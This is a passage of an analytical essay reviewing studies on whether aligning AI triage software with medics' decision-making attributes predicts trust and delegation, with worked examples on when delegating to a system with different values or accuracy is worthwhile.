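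For the third study, the team cut each scenario to six questions, added scores for the severity of each casualty's injuries, showed participants the options the decision-maker had not chosen, and changed how it turned answers into profiles. Alignment now predicted both trust and delegation for saving lives, but the results for quality of life stayed weak. The team then rescored the same data with a new method that compares a participant's answers with those of a larger group, and found a link for both attributes.

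The result for saving lives is encouraging, although the team made so many changes at once that nobody can tell which mattered. The result for quality of life is much weaker evidence, because the team changed the scoring after the original method failed. The comparison group's answers were unrelated to trust, which makes an accidental link less likely. But if there were no real link, three independent attempts would still produce at least one significant result 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³), compared with 5 per cent for a single attempt. The rescored result needs a test on new participants, with the scoring method fixed beforehand.

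### Experts and lay people

Trained medics might respond differently from lay people, since they have firmer views to compare with the software's. Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented early work on the approach in *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (May 2025), followed by a journal article, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (October 2025). Keswani and colleagues, summarising Summerville's 2025 work, report that people recruited online and military triage experts were both more likely to trust and delegate to AIs that they perceived as deciding the way they would. Perceived similarity is a looser measure than an alignment score, because someone who already likes a decision-maker may perceive it as more similar to themselves.

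Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians with no medical training, 218 recruited on Reddit and 45 on MTurk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant made choices in four triage scenarios, then saw a synthetic decision-maker's choices in four similar ones and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The decision-maker had made either the same choice as the participant or the opposite one. Some participants saw an explanation of the choice automatically, some had to press a button to see it, and some got none.

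When the decision-maker made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. If half the participants would have called the decision-maker trustworthy after it disagreed with them (odds of 1 to 1), about 65 per cent would have done so after it agreed (odds of 1.87 to 1). That increase is noticeable, but well short of a near-doubling in the share of participants. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 in the Reddit group and 0.22 in the MTurk group.

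Smith and colleagues' estimates indicate that explanations had more effect on people who disagreed with the decision-maker than on people who already agreed, although they conclude the opposite. The table converts these estimates into odds of a higher trust rating. The baseline is people who disagreed with the decision-maker and had to press a button.

| Explanation | Decision-maker disagreed | Decision-maker agreed |
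|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Shown automatically | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| None | 0.64 | 1.68 |

Getting no explanation, compared with having a button, lowered the odds by 36 per cent among people who disagreed with the decision-maker and by about 10 per cent among those who agreed. Neither the overall effect of explanations nor the difference between these groups was statistically significant, so the study can't show who benefits from an explanation. It also measured alignment as making the same choice, without profiling anyone's attributes, so the main result may just be that people trust those who agree with them.

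### Military medics

McVay and colleagues tested people who might use such software. They recruited 75 service members from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. They measured each person's attributes and chose the software profiles closest to and furthest from them. Participants then rated their trust in software with each of these two profiles and in baseline software with no target.

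Alignment correlated with trust at r = 0.22 when the software had one attribute to match and at 0.23 when it had several, and both results were statistically significant. Alignment therefore accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings (the square of the correlation). The rest reflects other things, such as how trusting each medic is, how they use the rating scale, and chance. If alignment and trust both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions and we pick two ratings at random, the better-aligned software will have the higher rating about 57 per cent of the time.

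Even that may overstate what a hospital would see. A correlation tends to be larger when the systems being compared are very different, and the team deliberately included the worst available match for each medic. Two commercial products would probably differ less.

The delegation results look far more impressive. When medics had to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned software 85 per cent of the time. They were also more likely to choose it when its alignment score was higher (odds ratio 2.75).

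These figures are compatible with a correlation of 0.22. In a forced choice, each medic compares two systems directly, so it doesn't matter that some medics give every system low ratings. A slight preference also counts as much as a strong one, as it did when people had to choose between two nearly identical kidney patients. The 85 per cent figure is good evidence that most medics preferred the aligned software, but not that they strongly preferred it. A forced choice also leaves out the option that matters most in practice, which is for medics to make the decision themselves.

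### The British trials, and the limits of blinding

Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials that the UK's defence research laboratory held with DARPA in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. Researchers measured how participants prioritised merit, affiliation, the number of lives saved and patients' later quality of life, first on a computer and then in virtual reality. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" that was either aligned or misaligned with them, and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate. Because the trials include quality of life, they could test SoarTech's rescored result on new people. Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026, and Langford reported in the *UK Defence Journal* that the analysis was still under way.

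The British researchers waited until after the exercise to tell participants that the medic was an AI. SoarTech's participants also didn't know whether they were rating people or machines, so in both studies a high rating can't come from enthusiasm for AI, a supplier's reputation or seeing a good alignment score.

Cohn and colleagues argue that, because everyone saw the same scenarios under the same conditions, any variation in trust must come from alignment. That doesn't follow, because a badly matched system may also look incompetent. Suppose it passes over a seriously wounded soldier to treat one with a sprained ankle, because its profile heavily weights how well each patient is likely to recover. A medic who gives it a low trust rating may be objecting to bad medicine, whatever he thinks about quality of life. Independent doctors could rate the medical quality of each decision, and researchers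 could then check whether alignment still predicts trust among decisions of equal quality.

Blinding also leaves open how medics will act when they know they are dealing with software, as they would in service. Earlier research gives no clear answer. Smith and colleagues cite Bigman and Gray, who found that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and Candrian and Scherer, who found that people delegated more readily to an AI than to a person. Telling half the participants in a trial at the start that they are dealing with software would show how much that knowledge matters for triage.

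Most of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers in one programme, set up to investigate whether alignment makes people more willing to delegate. All five people who wrote the SoarTech paper also co-wrote the civilian study. The evaluation team's slides list Brian Hu as one of the primary researchers, and his group built some of the aligned software. None of this makes the findings wrong, and SoarTech did publish its failure to find a link. Dstl's work adds another government and new participants, although it used DARPA's tools and methods.

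### What people say they want

The trials measured reactions to a system's choices. Keswani and colleagues instead asked 150 Americans what kind of reasoning they wanted behind such choices. Participants read about three hypothetical AIs. The first couldn't accurately report how it reached its decisions. The second reported its reasoning truthfully, but that reasoning was foreign to how humans think. The third also reported its reasoning truthfully, and it reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would.

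Assuming all three were equally accurate, 87 per cent of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer the human-like AI. Of 16 specific uses, a clear majority preferred it for five, including medical allocation, moral advice, bail and military targeting. Participants were least likely to have any preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, most participants called accuracy essential. More than a quarter also called it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter called this very desirable. Participants ranked a human-like AI that they could understand but not modify above a machine-like one that they could both understand and modify, which suggests that they valued familiar reasoning more than being able to modify the system.

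The wording may have influenced these answers, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is a mild insult. The human-like AI also reasoned like a sensible person in general, who may not reason much like the participant. More importantly, participants did not have to give up any accuracy to get familiar reasoning. Members of the citizens' juries on kidney transplants did face such a trade-off, and most chose accuracy over interpretability. The survey shows that many people want an AI that reasons as they do, but it did not measure how many errors they would accept in exchange.

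### When a user should delegate

Even if every medic trusted aligned software, we would still need to know whether that trust was justified. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat this as a problem of expected value. They point out that people often delegate to someone with different values because that person knows more, as when a client uses a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how far the agent shares the user's values, how accurate its beliefs are, and what actions are available to it (its reach).

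Suppose a user thinks a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as a needless referral. The table compares her with three hypothetical systems on the same 100 patients. The weighted error total is the number of missed emergencies times the ratio, plus the number of needless referrals.

| Who decides | Missed emergencies | Needless referrals | Cost at a ratio of 5 | Cost at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
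| The user alone | 4 | 16 | 36 | 56 |
| An accurate system set for a ratio of 3 | 3 | 8 | 23 | 38 |
| A weaker system set for her ratio of 5 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| A system that rarely refers anyone | 6 | 2 | 32 | 62 |

The user should delegate to the accurate system, even though its values differ from hers, and refuse the weaker system that shares her values. The accurate system makes fewer errors of both kinds than she does, so delegating to it would help her whatever her ratio is. If the supplier can reset it to her ratio of 5, it should help her even more.

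Values start to matter when a system makes fewer errors of one kind than the user but more of the other. The system that rarely refers anyone misses two more emergencies than the user and avoids 14 needless referrals. Delegating to it makes sense only for someone who considers a missed emergency less than 7 times as bad as a needless referral (14 ÷ 2). If the user's ratio is 5, they would gain slightly by delegating, but a colleague with a ratio of 10 would be making a mistake.

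Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which misalignment just outweighs better information. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, so opening it is worth 2 to her on average. Bob learns one of the two values that are not in the box. If he shared her values, she could expect 2.33 by letting him decide. But he is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more than she does or at 3 less, and with these biases she could expect only 1.92. Bob's information would raise Alice's expected value by 0.33, but his biases would lower it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

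The options available to software can matter as much as its accuracy. Software with data on free beds at every hospital in a region may find a place that the medic didn't know about. Herrmann and colleagues observe that delegating even to an agent who wants the worst for you can be rational, if its worst option is better for you than your best. But more options also add risk, because software that can divert ambulances across a region can do much more damage than software that only gives advice.

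So far the user has delegated only one kind of decision. Delegating every possible decision is far more demanding. Dorst and colleagues proved that, even if the user and the system have the same values, delegating everything is rational only if the user totally trusts the system's beliefs. Whenever she learns that the system expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect the same:

E_user[X | E_system(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t

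Suppose a doctor knows that the software overestimates risk for patients with kidney disease. When it puts such a patient's risk at 30 per cent or more, her own estimate is only 20 per cent. She doesn't totally trust it, so she should keep some decisions for herself. Herrmann and colleagues show that if the system's values may differ from hers, she could leave every decision to it only if she would also agree with its preferences between actions once she knew what it believed and valued. Few real systems will meet these conditions, but a hospital can still let software rank arriving patients and leave decisions about ending life support to doctors.

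The theory assumes that the user and the system both have consistent beliefs and maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, especially for neural networks. Error counts like those in the table come from past cases, and the main danger for a hospital is that a system whose behaviour changes with context may do much worse on new ones.

### What a readable specification adds

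The user in the example knew how each system would perform, but real users are less certain. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the accurate system performs as in the table, at a cost of 23, and a 25 per cent chance that someone has set it to keep beds free, which would mean many more missed emergencies and a cost of 80.

expected cost of delegating = 0.75 × 23 + 0.25 × 80 = 37.25

Deciding alone results in a loss of 36, so she should not delegate. If she could reliably find out how the system was set, she would delegate only to the good version.

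expected cost of checking first = 0.75 × 23 + 0.25 × 36 = 26.25

The check doesn't change the software at all, but it saves the equivalent of almost ten needless referrals per 100 patients.

A specification that designers, users and patients can all read makes such checks possible. SoarTech's trials did not test this benefit, because participants saw only a handful of decisions, without alignment scores or explanations. They could find out whether the software tended to decide as they would, but not what someone had set it to do.

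Suppose a hospital has published a ratio of 5, and its software advises a man with chest pain to stay at home. He has a heart attack that night. A nurse who knew the ratio could have predicted that the software would send home anyone with an estimated risk below 16.7 per cent, and could have phoned patients just under that threshold. Afterwards, an auditor can look up the man's estimated risk. If it was 20 per cent, the software broke the hospital's rule, and whoever supplied or configured it is responsible. If it was 12 per cent, the software followed the rule, and the auditor has to find out whether the estimate was reasonable. If it was, the board that chose the ratio is responsible, and the man's family can argue that 5 is too low. Without a published ratio, the family could only complain that the software was wrong, and the hospital could reply that all software makes mistakes.

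This works only if the specification accurately describes how the software behaves. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations matched to a user's criteria can steer the user's decisions, especially if the explanations are plausible but inaccurate. A specification that lists values doctors like could mislead them in the same way. Comparing the published ratio with the software's decisions guards against this.

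### When agreement misleads

Agreement can reassure users without giving them any new information. Suppose a doctor and a system each choose correctly between two options for 80 per cent of patients, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68 per cent of patients (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and when they agree they will be right 94 per cent of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). The doctor then has good reason to feel more confident when the system agrees with her. But if designers train the system to copy her perfectly, the two will always agree and still be right only 80 per cent of the time. If she underestimates the risk of heart attacks in women, the system will repeat her mistake each time and appear to confirm her judgement.

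People seem to respond to this kind of agreement. Keswani and colleagues cite Chanda and colleagues, who found that dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. They also cite Phillips and Malle, who found that people forgive a system's errors more readily if they think it follows sound ethical principles. Forgiveness is reasonable after an unlucky result but dangerous if it stops staff from reporting a system that keeps missing emergencies.

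A hospital can avoid much of this problem by building its doctors' values, but not their predictions, into the software. The software could use the cost ratio the doctors endorse but learn to estimate risk from patients' outcomes. According to Keswani and colleagues, some research suggests that an AI that reasons differently from people can catch errors they miss, although other findings conflict with this.

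A medic's trust is also no substitute for the patient's. A medic may trust software because it favours his own unit, which gives a wounded enemy reason to distrust it. None of the triage trials asked participants to rate the software as patients. A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* used a conjoint survey, in which people compare options that combine several features, to have patients weigh accuracy and the presence of a clinician. An alignment score measures neither. The patient also has less choice than the medic, who can refuse to delegate.

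### The programme's reply

DARPA's researchers can answer much of this criticism. They designed their systems for cases without an agreed answer, so nobody could count errors as in the table above. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence", meaning that the software should be competent and also match an expert's priorities. If two skilled medics would make different choices, and software has to stand in for one of them because she is busy with another patient, her own priorities are a better guide than those of a supplier who has never met her. Refusing to delegate also has drawbacks. Dstl suggests that greater confidence in delegating could allow medics to treat larger groups more quickly.

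This is a good answer where values are concerned, provided the medic's priorities are lawful. But cases mix questions of value with questions of fact. Some of the disagreement between the physicians in São Paulo was about prognosis, and a prognosis can be wrong. SoarTech reduced such disagreements in its third study by showing everyone the same injury scores, which a medic under fire may not have. Even when a case has no single right answer, many answers can still be wrong. Two medics may reasonably disagree about which of two casualties to treat first, but both would be wrong to overlook a collapsed lung.

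Before a medic hands such decisions to software, she needs to know how often it makes mistakes when experts agree and how closely it matches her priorities when they disagree. The trust trials measured only how closely the priorities matched. A medic who took part could reasonably prefer the aligned software to the baseline and still keep the decision herself.
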